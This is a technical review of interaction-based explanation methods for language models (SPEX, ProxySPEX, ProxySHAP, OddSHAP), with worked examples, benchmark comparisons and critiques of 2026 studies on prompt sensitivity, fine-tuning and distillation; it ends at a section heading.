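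The paper reports a gain over marginal methods of up to 20%, measured in points of R², on long inputs. The gain varies a great deal. On DROP, it was 0.24 for passages of 128 to 255 words but only 0.04 for passages of 256 to 511. Kang and colleagues' conference poster shows somewhat smaller gains for Sentiment than the paper's table implies, with the poster's figures falling from 0.19 to 0.09 as the reviews get longer.

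The perfect score on the shortest reviews is weak evidence for the algorithm. An 11-word review has only 2,048 masked versions, fewer than the 16,128 runs in the budget, so SPEX could observe nearly all of them. The results for long reviews are more informative because the runs cover a negligible fraction of the masked versions.

For short prompts, listing every candidate interaction works about as well as SPEX and sometimes slightly better, as with the HotpotQA prompts of 16 to 31 sentences. Kang and colleagues suggest refining SPEX to check the number of units and the maximum order first, then run a LASSO over all the low-order Fourier coefficients when that is computationally feasible. They found that the LASSO usually predicted outputs better than regression on AND functions.

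SHAP had an R² of -17.31 on the longest reviews, much worse than always guessing the average output. This is weak evidence about SHAP's usefulness, since Shapley values are meant to add up to the full prompt's score, not to predict the outputs of heavily masked prompts. LIME and Banzhaf values are the fairer comparison.

SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients in the shortest reviews but 82 in the longest. R² fell from 1.00 to 0.71 over the same range, so SPEX probably missed more interactions in long reviews, and the lower count is not good evidence that long reviews involve fewer. With b = 4 instead of 8, SPEX needs a sixteenth as many runs, and Kang and colleagues report that it still often predicted outputs better than linear and second-order models.

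### Removing words and matching human labels

Kang and colleagues also tested how well each method finds the units that matter most in the full prompt, which is a different task from predicting the outputs of random masks. They used each method to choose the three to seven units whose removal should change the output most, removed those units, and measured the actual change. On prompts of 32 to 63 units, SPEX was about as good as second-order indices for Sentiment and better than every other method for DROP and HotpotQA. On longer prompts, it outperformed the marginal methods on all three datasets.

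On Sentiment, the removals typically changed the score by about 100% or more. On the question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA, they changed it by at most about 1.4%, judging by the scales of the charts. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because they depend on where zero lies on each scale. Still, SPEX's advantage on DROP and HotpotQA involves only very small changes in the score.

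HotpotQA also allows a comparison with human judgement, because annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. For each method, Kang and colleagues calculated the average fraction of marked sentences across the ten strongest interactions. They compared SPEX with third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, since no question needs more than three sentences. SPEX was ahead by 8.8 percentage points with 1,344 model runs, 9.2 with 5,376 and 6.2 with 21,504. But the chart's scale ends at about 30%, so annotators had not marked most of the sentences in the top interactions.

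One HotpotQA example with 128 sentences asks what day of the week a magazine comes out, given that it nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award in 2017. The answer requires one sentence about his nomination for the TV Choice Awards and two from the article on the magazine *TV Choice*, which goes on sale every Tuesday. The strongest third-order interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly these three sentences, out of 341,376 possible triples.

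This is an impressive match, but the average score does not really test interactions. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, point out that the annotations are a flat list that doesn't show which facts the reader has to combine. Suppose annotators marked sentences A, B and C, but the question requires combining only A and B. An explanation that lists the pair A and C gets full marks for that entry, just like one that lists A and B. The labels also record what a person needs to answer the question, while the model may use a shortcut, so a low score could reflect the model's behaviour rather than a failure of the method.

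### The trolley problem

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate GPT-4o mini's wrong answers to the altered trolley problem, in which nobody is in the trolley's path and pulling the lever may strain you because you haven't stretched. The model still labeled the statement "You should not pull the lever" false 92.1% of the time.

The value function was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", so words that push the model towards the wrong answer have negative scores. SHAP gave negative scores to the two uses of "trolley" and suggested that the last sentence, about stretching, helped the model. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley", which is one of 178,365 possible sets of four words in the 47-word passage. Kang and colleagues think the model may be overfitted to the standard puzzle.

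In the later synonym test by Butler and colleagues, the failures almost disappeared when they replaced all four words, but not when they replaced only "trolley" with a word such as "tram". This shows that the four words together matter more than "trolley" alone, but it doesn't establish a fourth-order interaction, because replacing all four also removes their separate effects and any interactions between pairs. Suppose replacing "trolley" lowers the log-odds of the wrong answer by 0.5, and replacing "pulling" and "lever" lowers them by another 5.5. The failure rate would fall from 92% to 88% and then to 3%, even though the effects on the log-odds just add.

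The results are also hard to reconcile with a pure AND effect, which would disappear if any one of the four words were missing. Perhaps "tram" is close enough in meaning to "trolley" to preserve the effect, in which case substituting a synonym is a much weaker change than masking the word. Testing every combination of original words and synonyms would show which explanation is right, and would require only 16 versions of the prompt.

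Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did almost as badly on the puzzle, answering correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 trials, but different words were responsible. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence and found a strong third-order interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". When Kang and colleagues deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%, as the scores predicted. This is good evidence for the SPEX explanation because the result was surprising: the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever, so it ought to help. The model still got nearly four in five answers wrong without the sentence, so it accounts for only a small part of the failure.

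### Where SPEX falls short

According to Kang and colleagues, the main requirement is sparsity. If a value function has thousands of large coefficients, most bins contain several of them and decoding can't start. Setting t = 5 also limits the order of the interactions, because the decoder isn't designed to recover sets of more than five units. They chose this value because most of the large interactions they saw had fewer than five units.

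Noise in the value function can make recovery harder too. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) applies SPEX to a model that generates proteins. It considers interactions of up to five units and computes each value from 64 samples. The value functions were again sparse and mostly low-order. With the same budget, SPEX predicted the samples' average score better than their maximum score. The paper suggests that the maximum may vary more by chance.

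The interactions are also hard to interpret. An explanation may contain a hundred coefficients, and Kang and colleagues say that going through them by hand can be slow. The signs can also be misread because they depend on the mask convention. On the poster, where 1 marks a masked word, "impress" has a Fourier coefficient of +0.37 in the phrase "never fails to impress", meaning that the word makes the review more favourable. Under the convention in the paper's formulas, the same coefficient would mean that the word makes the review less favourable.

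Sanchez and Yu raise the same concern, which carries some weight because Yu also co-wrote the SPEX paper. They grade interpretation methods on five levels of evidence, and SPEX partly meets three. One of these is transfer to new settings, and they note that SPEX works with any model but has been tested on only a handful of datasets. They say it has not addressed the other two, which are whether different users would understand the results in the same way and whether the results lead to actions that work in practice. The trolley replacements are a small step towards testing such actions. A useful start on testing whether users would reach the same understanding would be to run SPEX several times with new random masks and see whether the same interactions come back.

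The most immediate obstacle is the amount of computation required. Tens of thousands of runs are practical for DistilBERT or a model with 3 billion parameters, but Butler and colleagues say they can be too many for large models. SPEX fixes its masks before the first run, so it can't use early results to decide what to test next. ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it also uses hierarchy.

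## How can the number of model runs be reduced?

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX because it trains a proxy model to predict the language model's output from a mask. Once trained, the proxy can predict the output for any mask with almost no computation, and researchers can calculate its interactions directly. Two later methods, ProxySHAP and OddSHAP, use the same kind of proxy and then try to correct its errors.

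### The four steps of ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues start with random masks, each keeping any given unit with probability one half, and run the language model on all of them.

The second step fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Each split in a decision tree sends the masks that keep one particular unit down one branch and the masks that hide it down the other, and each endpoint, or leaf, gives a predicted output. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each new tree to the errors of the previous ones, and adds up the predictions. The researchers chose among 500, 1,000 and 5,000 trees by cross-validation, which tests each setting on masks left out of the fitting.

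The third step converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps only the largest, about 200 in the tests described earlier. A fourth step refits those coefficients by regression on the original outputs. ProxySPEX includes this step only if it lowers the cross-validation error.

### How a path in a tree becomes an interaction

The invented review from the first section had outputs of 0 with both words masked, -1 with only "never", -2 with only "fails", and +1 with both. A tree-fitting algorithm picks the split that reduces the error most. Splitting on "never" separates outputs that average -1 from outputs that average 0. Splitting on "fails" gives two groups that both average -0.5, which doesn't help, so "never" comes first. Suppose the tree then splits on "fails" only where "never" is kept. It has three leaves:

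- "never" masked: -1
- "never" kept and "fails" masked: -1
- both kept: +1

The conversion to Fourier coefficients starts at the leaves and works upwards. At a split on unit i, the new coefficient of each set already found is half the sum of its coefficients in the two branches. The coefficient of the same set with i added is half of the masked branch's coefficient minus the kept branch's. The lower split therefore gives (-1 + 1)/2 = 0 for the empty set and (-1 - 1)/2 = -1 for "fails". The top split combines these two coefficients with the single leaf on the other side, which has a coefficient of -1 for the empty set.

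| Set | Calculation at the top split | First tree | Second tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | (-1 + 0)/2 | -0.5 | 0 | -0.5 |
| "never" | (-1 - 0)/2 | -0.5 | 0 | -0.5 |
| "fails" | (0 + (-1))/2 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| both | (0 - (-1))/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The pair has a coefficient because both words lie on the same path. The first tree is wrong by +1 and -1 on the two prompts where "never" is masked and correct on the other two. The second tree in the table predicts those errors exactly, so the totals equal the review's true Fourier coefficients.

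Trees can find this pair, which a search through single-word scores would miss. After its first split, a tree can detect that "fails" changes the output by 2 among the prompts that keep "never".

Trees have no such starting point when none of an interaction's subsets matters. This is why they fit poorly to the function built from ten random sets of five units, where a tree has to make four splits that don't improve the fit before a fifth one does. When Butler and colleagues also gave coefficients to all the subsets of the ten sets, boosted trees fitted far better than the LASSO, small neural networks or random forests. Random forests average trees that are each trained to fit the whole function, while boosting lets different trees fit different groups of interactions.

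SPEX doesn't rely on hierarchy, so it is the obvious alternative for functions that lack hierarchy, although this comparison did not include SPEX. If a proxy has a low R² on new masks, it predicts the language model badly, and its interactions may have little to do with the language model's.

### How many runs ProxySPEX needs

Butler and colleagues set the number of runs to α·n·log₂(n) and tried values of α from 2 to 8. For n = 256 units, log₂(n) is 8, so the number of runs ranges from 2 × 256 × 8 = 4,096 to 8 × 256 × 8 = 16,384. The last column below shows how many runs SPEX would need with the settings from the previous section.

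| Units | ProxySPEX, α = 2 | ProxySPEX, α = 8 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 768 | 3,072 | 27,648 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 35,328 |
| 1,000 | 19,932 | 79,726 | 43,008 |

The ProxySPEX budget grows much faster with prompt length than the SPEX budget and can exceed it at 1,000 units. The ProxySPEX formula is a rule of thumb that assumes the number of large interactions grows in proportion to n. The SPEX settings keep the number of bins fixed, which works only if the number of large interactions stays roughly constant. The ProxySPEX experiments stopped at 512 units, so they don't show that the tenfold saving holds for longer prompts.

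The experiments used four datasets:

| Dataset | Units in each input | Inputs | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 256–512 words | 20 | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | 50 | a Llama model |
| DROP | 256–512 words | 50 | a Llama model |
| MS-COCO | 60–85 image patches and caption words | 50 | CLIP |

The paper is unclear about which Llama models produced the results. The main text lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for DROP, but the appendix lists a compressed version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for both.

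On 1,000 new masks per input, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than the LASSO. ProxySPEX kept improving with more model runs after the LASSO had stopped, as one would expect if interactions cause much of the remaining variation. SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only at the larger numbers of runs.

ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs on Sentiment and MS-COCO. These tests used DistilBERT and CLIP, so the tenfold saving may not carry over to models that generate text. The saving in total time was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. It should be closer to tenfold for a large model, where the runs take up most of the time.

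Butler and colleagues also ran a removal test like the one for SPEX. They could choose which units to remove for the LASSO by sorting its coefficients, but with interactions, the effect of removing one unit depends on which others are missing, so they used an integer program, a standard method for optimising yes-or-no choices. The units chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than those chosen by the LASSO. With the same number of model runs, SPEX beat the LASSO only on Sentiment.

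### Correcting the proxy's errors

If the trees fail to learn part of the language model's behaviour, the interactions calculated from them will be wrong, and additional runs may not fix this. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, addresses this problem by splitting each interaction score into two parts. If g is the proxy, then

φ_S(f) = φ_S(g) + φ_S(f - g)

The equation holds for any index that satisfies the linearity axiom. ProxySHAP exactly calculates the first part, which is the proxy's own score, and estimates the second, which is the score of the proxy's errors.

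For the exact part, ProxySHAP goes through the leaves of each tree. Suppose the path to a leaf with value c requires ℓ units to be masked and r units to be kept. The leaf contributes to the score of a set S only if all s units of S are on that path. For the Banzhaf interaction index, the contribution is

c · (-1)^u / 2^(ℓ+r-s)

where u is the number of units in S that the path requires to be masked. For the Shapley interaction index, it is

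c · (-1)^u / [(a+b+1) · C(a+b, a)]

where a and b count the kept and masked units on the path that are not in S.

In the first tree above, two leaves have both words on their paths. The leaf with "fails" masked contributes -1 × (-1) = 1, and the leaf with both kept contributes 1. Together they give the pair a score of 2. The second tree adds another 2, so the total is 4, which matches the interaction calculated in the first section.

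The leaf formula scores one set in time proportional to the number of nodes in the trees. Fourier extraction can take much longer because a tree of depth d can have up to 4^d coefficients, or about a million at depth 10. On nine datasets, the leaf formula was usually from 2 to more than 10,000 times faster, though Fourier extraction was sometimes slightly faster for triples in trees of depth three. The leaf formula's speed makes deeper trees practical, and Thies and colleagues found these increasingly useful as the number of model runs grew.

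The error estimate requires no new model runs, because ProxySHAP already has the proxy's error on every mask it used. It combines these errors with the same weights and signs that SHAP-IQ applies to the outputs. If it used all 2ⁿ masks, the corrected scores would be exact.

### When the correction helps

The correction reduces the proxy's bias but adds random error, because it uses only a sample of masks. For Shapley interactions of order k, the variance bound that Thies and colleagues prove for SHAP-IQ is, in full, a constant times

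- M² · log(n) / B when k = 1
- M² · n^(k-1) / B when k is 2 or more

Here B is the number of runs and M is the largest absolute value of the function. Masks are drawn so that every number of visible units is equally likely. In ProxySHAP the function is f - g, so M is the proxy's largest absolute error. If that error is a tenth of the model's largest absolute output, the bound is 100 times lower than for SHAP-IQ alone. The proof does not strictly cover the method, because ProxySHAP uses the same masks for the proxy and the correction. Separate masks would avoid this problem but gave worse results in practice.

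Thies and colleagues recommend the correction when there are fewer than 30 units or when the budget is far larger than n^(k-1). For 100 units, n^(k-1) is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for triples.

The rule does not define "far larger", but the experiments suggest that the margin must be large. With 90 units, the correction improved Shapley scores for pairs only when the budget was large. For medium-sized problems, it helped above about 10,000 runs. With more than 30 units, correcting the scores of triples made them worse, even with a large budget. At 31 units, n² is 961, so 10,000 runs is already about ten times n².

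With 35,000 runs, the correction stopped helping for Banzhaf pairs at about 35 units, even though Banzhaf interactions should in theory be easier to correct. Their variance bound grows with √n instead of n^(k-1), but it also contains a factor of 4^k, which may matter more at these sizes.

### Where the ranking changes

Thies and colleagues compared the methods on 54 datasets, usually with 30 predictions from each. They measured the squared error of the estimated interaction scores relative to the squared size of the true scores. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude, but the best method depended on the number of units, the interaction order and the number of model runs allowed.

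KernelSHAP-IQ was sometimes the best method for estimating pairwise Shapley interactions when there were slightly more than 30 units and many model runs, such as on datasets with 33, 35 and 36 units. Its regression includes every candidate set, so it becomes impractical as the number of units or the interaction order increases.

A version of ProxySHAP that replaces the trees with a linear formula with interaction terms also beat the trees on some datasets, but the trees were nearly always better for triples. The trees scaled to 1,776 units, where 2,000 trees of depth three worked much better than the default 100 trees of depth six.

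The benchmark provides little evidence about language models, however. Only one of the 54 datasets consists of text, and its prompts have 14 tokens. Another 46 contain tabular data, five images and two molecules. Of the 25 datasets with more than 25 units, 24 use a model that is an ensemble of boosted trees, which gives a tree-based proxy an advantage. But ProxySHAP also did well on synthetic functions with 70 and 90 units that were not built from trees.

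The test most relevant to long prompts used CLIP on 200 image-caption pairs, each with about 60 to 72 units. ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations for its running time than ProxySPEX or a method based on linear regression. The correction made the calculation about ten times slower and did not improve the results.

The comparison also put ProxySPEX at somewhat of a disadvantage. Thies and colleagues used default settings for the trees and kept only enough Fourier coefficients to account for 95% of their total squared size. Omitting the rest hardly affects predictions on random masks, but a Shapley interaction sums the coefficients of many sets, so many small omissions can produce a large error. When they raised the cutoff, the ProxySPEX scores moved closer to those of ProxySHAP, but the method required more computation.

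### Better estimates of single-unit scores

Interactions can also help estimate ordinary Shapley values, even if the researcher only wants one score per unit. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, base their method, OddSHAP, on a property of the Fourier formula given earlier:

φ_i = -2 × sum of F(S)/s over all S containing i with s odd

Even-order Fourier coefficients have no effect on Shapley values. In the review, the pair's coefficient of 1 is the largest of the four, yet changing it to 0 would leave the Shapley values of "never" and "fails" at 1 and 0. The four outputs would become -1, 0, -1 and 0, with no interaction. Shapley values alone therefore can't distinguish a review with a strong interaction from one without any.

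This is consistent with the earlier result that the Shapley value gives each word half of the pair's Möbius coefficient. Single-word Fourier coefficients average over prompts with and without the other word, so they already include that half.

Every value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

f_odd(S) = [f(S) - f(Sᶜ)]/2 and f_even(S) = [f(S) + f(Sᶜ)]/2

where Sᶜ contains all the units that S leaves out. The odd part contains all the odd-order Fourier terms, so it determines the Shapley values completely.

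This explains why researchers get better Shapley estimates when they sample masks in complementary pairs, a common practice that previously lacked a general justification. Suppose a regression's prediction for one mask has an odd error of p and an even error of q. For the complementary mask, the errors are -p and q. If both masks have equal weight, their total squared error is

(p + q)² + (-p + q)² = 2p² + 2q²

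The regression can then fit the odd and even parts independently, so mistakes in the even part don't affect the Shapley values. Adding all the pairs to a linear regression, or all the fourth-order terms to a third-order one, therefore leaves the estimated Shapley values unchanged.

OddSHAP samples complementary masks, fits boosted trees, and uses ProxySPEX to choose the largest odd-order interactions. It then regresses the odd part of the outputs on these interactions and the single-unit terms. By default, it allows one term for every ten runs, so 100 units and 10,000 runs give 100 single-unit terms and 900 interactions. With fewer than ten runs per unit, it skips the regression and returns the trees' Shapley values.

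Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP on eight models with 14 to 101 units. At about 100 runs per unit, OddSHAP had an average rank of 1.50, the best of the 11 methods. RegressionMSR, an earlier method that corrects a tree proxy in the same way as ProxySHAP but only for single units, had an average rank of 2.62. OddSHAP beat RegressionMSR on all six boosted-tree models, but RegressionMSR had slightly lower average errors on the two neural networks, including DistilBERT, the only language model in the test.

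Another competing method, FFD-RD, assumes no interactions of order five or higher. It did better than OddSHAP on most of the tree models but much worse on the two neural networks. Fumagalli and colleagues estimated the strength of these high-order interactions directly and found them substantial in the neural networks. Low-order interactions may still explain most of an output, but dropping all the higher-order ones can noticeably distort the scores.

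OddSHAP's regression time grows with the cube of the number of runs unless the user limits the number of interactions. Pairing also halves the number of independent rows in the regression, though paired masks did better than unpaired ones in all the reported tests.

### Choosing a method

The best method depends on the number of units, the number of model runs available, and whether the goal is to predict outputs or estimate a particular index.

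| Goal | Number of units | Runs available | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any index | up to about 14 | 16,384 for 14 units | Run every mask and calculate exact scores |
| Scores for pairs or triples | 15–29 | a few thousand | ProxySHAP with the correction |
| Scores for pairs | about 30–40 | tens of thousands | Compare KernelSHAP-IQ with ProxySHAP |
| Scores for pairs | about 40–90 | well above 10,000 | ProxySHAP; the correction may help Shapley scores |
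| Scores for pairs or triples | larger problems | limited | ProxySHAP without the correction |
| A short list of interactions that predicts outputs | tens to hundreds | 2 to 8 times n·log₂(n) | ProxySPEX |
| Interactions without large subsets | up to about 1,000 | tens of thousands | SPEX |
| Shapley values only | any | at least 10 per unit | OddSHAP or RegressionMSR |

The boundaries are approximate, and most of the ones for ProxySHAP and KernelSHAP-IQ come from tabular data. ProxySPEX has the most direct evidence for long prompts because its tests included question answering with Llama models.

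The way a method samples masks can matter as much as the method itself. In the earlier example of an interaction among ten words, about one in 1,024 ProxySPEX masks leaves all ten visible. ProxySHAP makes every number of visible units equally likely, which raises this to about one in 11. Its proxy therefore has a much better chance of learning interactions that matter in the full prompt but disappear when half the words are missing.

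## What do interactions reveal about prompt wording, fine-tuning and distillation?

Four studies from 2026 use interactions to compare models with each other, or one model before and after training. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues) examines why trivial changes to a prompt alter the answer. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang and colleagues) examines what supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) adds and removes. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues) covers distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Lou and colleagues ask whether different models rely on the same interactions.

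| Study | Models | Datasets | Units | Output explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 50 open models | ARC and MMLU (multiple choice) | words of the question and options | log-odds of the correct answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | GoEmotions, Unilaw-R1-Data, Dolly-15k | selected words; fewer than 10 are often enough | log-odds of the first token of the correct response |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 students, 3 teachers | Dolly-15k | words of the instruction | log-odds of the reference answer, using the average (geometric mean) probability of its tokens |
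| Lou and colleagues | 15 open models | financial texts, WikiText | tokens, words or phrases | log-odds of the next token |

All four build on Li and Zhang's method, although Wang and colleagues calculate only AND effects. With so few units, the researchers can score every combination directly and don't need SPEX or a proxy model.

### Why a capital letter can change the answer

Qin and colleagues give the example "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs", with the options chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles. The question's nine words and the four options make 13 units that can each be masked or left visible, so there are 8,192 masked versions. The rest of the prompt, such as the heading "Answers:", is never masked.

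When the researchers changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS", the model switched from the correct option, dogs, to chickens. They calculated the interactions under both headings:

| Words | Effect with "Answers" | Effect with "ANSWERS" | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| lay, eggs | 0.6242 | 0.6076 | 0.03 |
| NOT, lay, eggs, dogs | 0.5175 | -0.0594 | 2 |

The relative change is the difference between the two effects divided by the average of their absolute values. The model still combines "lay" with "eggs", but the interaction that links the negation to dogs has almost vanished. This suggests that the new heading made the model answer as if "NOT" were missing, since chickens do lay eggs. This explanation is plausible, but to confirm it, a researcher would have to restore the lost interaction and see whether the correct answer returned.

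The Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity score (IPS) averages the relative change over all large interactions, which are those above 10% of the largest one under either prompt. It then averages over questions and over pairs drawn from five templates that differ only in capital letters and punctuation. Out of a maximum of 2, the 50 models scored between 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3.

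These scores are high. If the effects under two templates were unrelated, with random signs and exponentially distributed sizes, the average would be at least 1.5, and 38 of the 50 models exceed that. When the answer changed between templates, about half of the large interactions reversed their sign, as chance would produce. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues see this as hidden instability in the model's reasoning, but it could also mean that many of the measured interactions are noise. The formula can also exaggerate small changes because it counts every change of sign as 2, whether an effect goes from 1 to -1 or from 0.11 to -0.01.

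### What makes a model less sensitive to wording?

Qin and colleagues associate lower scores with fine-tuning, larger model size, a dense architecture rather than a mixture of experts (MoE), and worked examples in the prompt.

Fine-tuned (instruct or chat) models scored lower than their base models in 14 of 15 pairs, and the average drop across all 15 pairs was about 0.09. Some chat models, such as Llama 2's, also went through reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. The largest drop, 0.21 for Qwen2-7B, also comes from a pair in which the two models had different mask tokens.

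Scores vary with model size in most families. In the Qwen2.5 instruct models, they fall steadily from 1.684 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.268 at 72 billion. In the OLMo-2 family, they fall from 1.739 at 1 billion parameters to 1.629 at 7 billion, then barely change, reaching 1.623 at 32 billion.

The evidence on MoE models is mixed. Qin and colleagues report that they are more sensitive than dense models even when the number of active parameters is similar. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, scores 1.580, worse than the 1.484 of the dense Qwen3-4B-Instruct. But OLMoE-7B-Instruct, with 1 billion active parameters, scores 1.723, slightly better than the 1.739 of the dense OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

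Among the prompts with examples, those with one worked example usually produced the largest reduction. However, the one-shot templates also include an instruction to choose the single best answer, which the five standard templates lack, so the instruction may explain part of the reduction.

All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among up to a third of the words. Interactions among more than two thirds of the words were the least stable, and their stability changed little. Noise could produce much of this pattern, because AND scores amplify errors in the outputs much more for large sets of words than for small ones. The search for a short list of AND and OR effects may reduce this amplification but is unlikely to remove it. A useful control would be to recalculate IPS after randomly changing the outputs for one template by about as much as the second template changes them.

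IPS should also be tested against simpler measures. It falls as output consistency rises, and output consistency (how often a model gives the same answer under different templates) takes only one run per template. Qin and colleagues argue that IPS is better than comparing the model's final hidden states, because the instruct model's hidden states were more stable in only 7 of 15 pairs by cosine similarity and 9 of 15 by distance. This argument holds only if instruct models really are more stable. It would be more convincing to test which measure best predicts changes in the answer under new templates, and to include the change in the log-odds of the correct answer, which takes as little compute as output consistency.

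### What fine-tuning adds and removes

Zhang and colleagues compare the interactions in a model before fine-tuning with those at later points in training. They call an interaction "removed" if it was on the list of large interactions before fine-tuning but no longer is, "preserved" if it stayed on the list throughout, and "new" otherwise.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on Reddit comments labelled with emotions, two of those models on legal questions, and Gemma-3-4B on general instructions. All the models had already been trained to follow instructions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and made 30 passes through the data.

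They report that the models lost many interactions, mostly of high order, within roughly the first 1,000 steps. In a second stage, the models gained many new high-order interactions as the gap between training loss and test loss grew. The preserved interactions mostly involved few words and became stronger.

The study judges the quality of interactions in two ways. The first is whether a second model, fine-tuned on the same data, shares the interaction, with the same sign. Shared interactions usually made up more than half of the total strength of the preserved interactions, but almost never that much of the removed ones. The paper calls shared interactions "generalizable", which means only that they occur in another model, not that they help with new examples.

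The second is the share of the effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel:

ρ = |sum of the effects| / sum of their absolute values

For effects of 0.4, 0.3 and -0.6, ρ is 0.1/1.3, or about 0.08. In the experiments, ρ was close to zero for removed interactions and highest for preserved ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and that the model's predictions depend mainly on the preserved interactions.

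As further evidence, the paper adds up only the preserved effects, converts the total to a probability and calculates the loss on test examples. This loss is lower than the one calculated from the removed effects. But the result largely repeats the finding about cancellation. If the removed effects add up to zero, they correspond to a probability of 50% for the correct token, while preserved effects that add up to 3 correspond to 95%. The calculation changes nothing inside the model, so it can't show that the model needs the preserved interactions.

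How short the useful stage is also depends on whether it is measured in training steps or in passes through the data. Each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps cover 64,000 examples, which is more than one pass through the 58,000 Reddit comments and more than four through the instruction dataset of about 15,000. The later stage therefore repeats the same data many times, which commonly causes overfitting. Because this stage adds no new examples, the experiment gives little support to the paper's suggestion that collecting more fine-tuning data may have limited value.

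Zhang and colleagues propose using interactions to decide when to stop training. Developers usually decide this by watching the loss on held-out examples, which takes much less time than extracting interactions at 30 to 50 seconds per example. Since the second stage coincides with a growing gap between training and test loss, interactions would be worth the extra time only if they gave an earlier or more accurate warning than the loss does.

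### What a student takes from its teacher

Wang and colleagues compared six distillation methods using student models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the interaction strengths are. It is 0 when all strengths are equal and close to 1 when a few interactions account for nearly all the strength.

The interactions became more concentrated after distillation, mainly because those involving at least a third of the words shrank towards zero. Students trained only with supervised fine-tuning did not show this to a similar degree. The study uses only AND effects, and redundant words produce many of those, so lower redundancy could explain some of the change.

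The researchers also compared the strongest 10% of interactions in the student with the strongest 10% in the teacher:

| Student | Before distillation | After, lowest of six methods | After, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-0.1B | 19.81% | 23.05% | 26.96% |
| OPT-1.3B | 21.96% | 21.47% | 26.54% |
| LLaMA-7B | 21.35% | 21.55% | 31.60% |

Two random lists would overlap by 10%. Distillation increased the overlap in 17 of these 18 cases, but even the best student shared less than a third of its strongest interactions with the teacher. The baseline is the student before any training on the task, so some of the increase may come from learning the dataset rather than imitating the teacher. Measuring the overlap for a student fine-tuned without a teacher would help separate the two effects.

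Distillation methods that performed better tended to produce more overlap in complex interactions. Performance was measured with ROUGE-L, which scores how closely the wording of an answer follows a reference answer. The average correlation between overlap and ROUGE-L was 0.81 for complex interactions and 0.34 for simple ones. If each correlation compares only the six methods, 0.81 is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the agreement across several students strengthens the evidence.

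Of the four studies, only the one by Wang and colleagues tries to change the interactions directly, by adding a penalty on complex interactions to the training loss. In most settings, the penalty improved both ROUGE-L and scores given by GPT-5, including on three benchmarks that the students had not trained on. A stronger penalty made the interactions even sparser but eventually reduced performance and overlap with the teacher, so sparsity alone does not make a better student.

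The penalty is also less specific than its name, the Complex Interaction Penalty, suggests. Calculating every complex interaction would take too long, so the method randomly divides the words into up to three groups and treats each group as one unit. The penalty for a single group is then the size of

f(group) - f(∅)

which includes the separate effect of every word in the group. The penalty for two groups includes simple pairs with one word in each. The method therefore discourages large changes in the output whenever big parts of the instruction are missing. That may be useful regularisation, but the improvement does not show that complex interactions were what held the students back. Applying the same penalty to simple interactions would be a good control.

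### Do different models use the same interactions?

Lou and colleagues count an interaction as shared if it is on both models' lists of large interactions for the same prompt and next token, and has the same sign. For example, in one model the interaction between "strong" and "spatial" adds 0.87 to the log-odds of "variation". A second model shares this interaction if its list also includes the pair with a positive effect, even a much weaker one.

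The shared interactions were simpler and mostly positive, and they accounted for most of the predicted token's score. For some prompts, however, the unshared interactions dominated. Lou and colleagues also report that more advanced models share more interactions with each other, and suggest that training may be leading these models towards common patterns.

Models share more simple interactions than complex ones partly because there are fewer possible simple ones. Ten words form ten single-word sets but 252 five-word sets. If two models each choose five single words at random, they will share half of them on average. If they each choose 20 five-word sets at random, they will share 8% on average. Showing that models agree especially on simple interactions would require comparing the overlap at each order with the overlap expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues' test of generalizability has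 the same problem. Wang and colleagues largely avoid it by ranking simple and complex interactions separately and taking the same percentage of each.

The models are not fully independent either. They include several generations of Qwen and LLaMA, as well as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, which DeepSeek built from a LLaMA model. The greater agreement among advanced models may simply reflect that they predict the same tokens more often. Comparing pairs of models whose output probabilities agree equally well would test whether the interactions provide information beyond the outputs.

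### How much does the agreement between the studies count?

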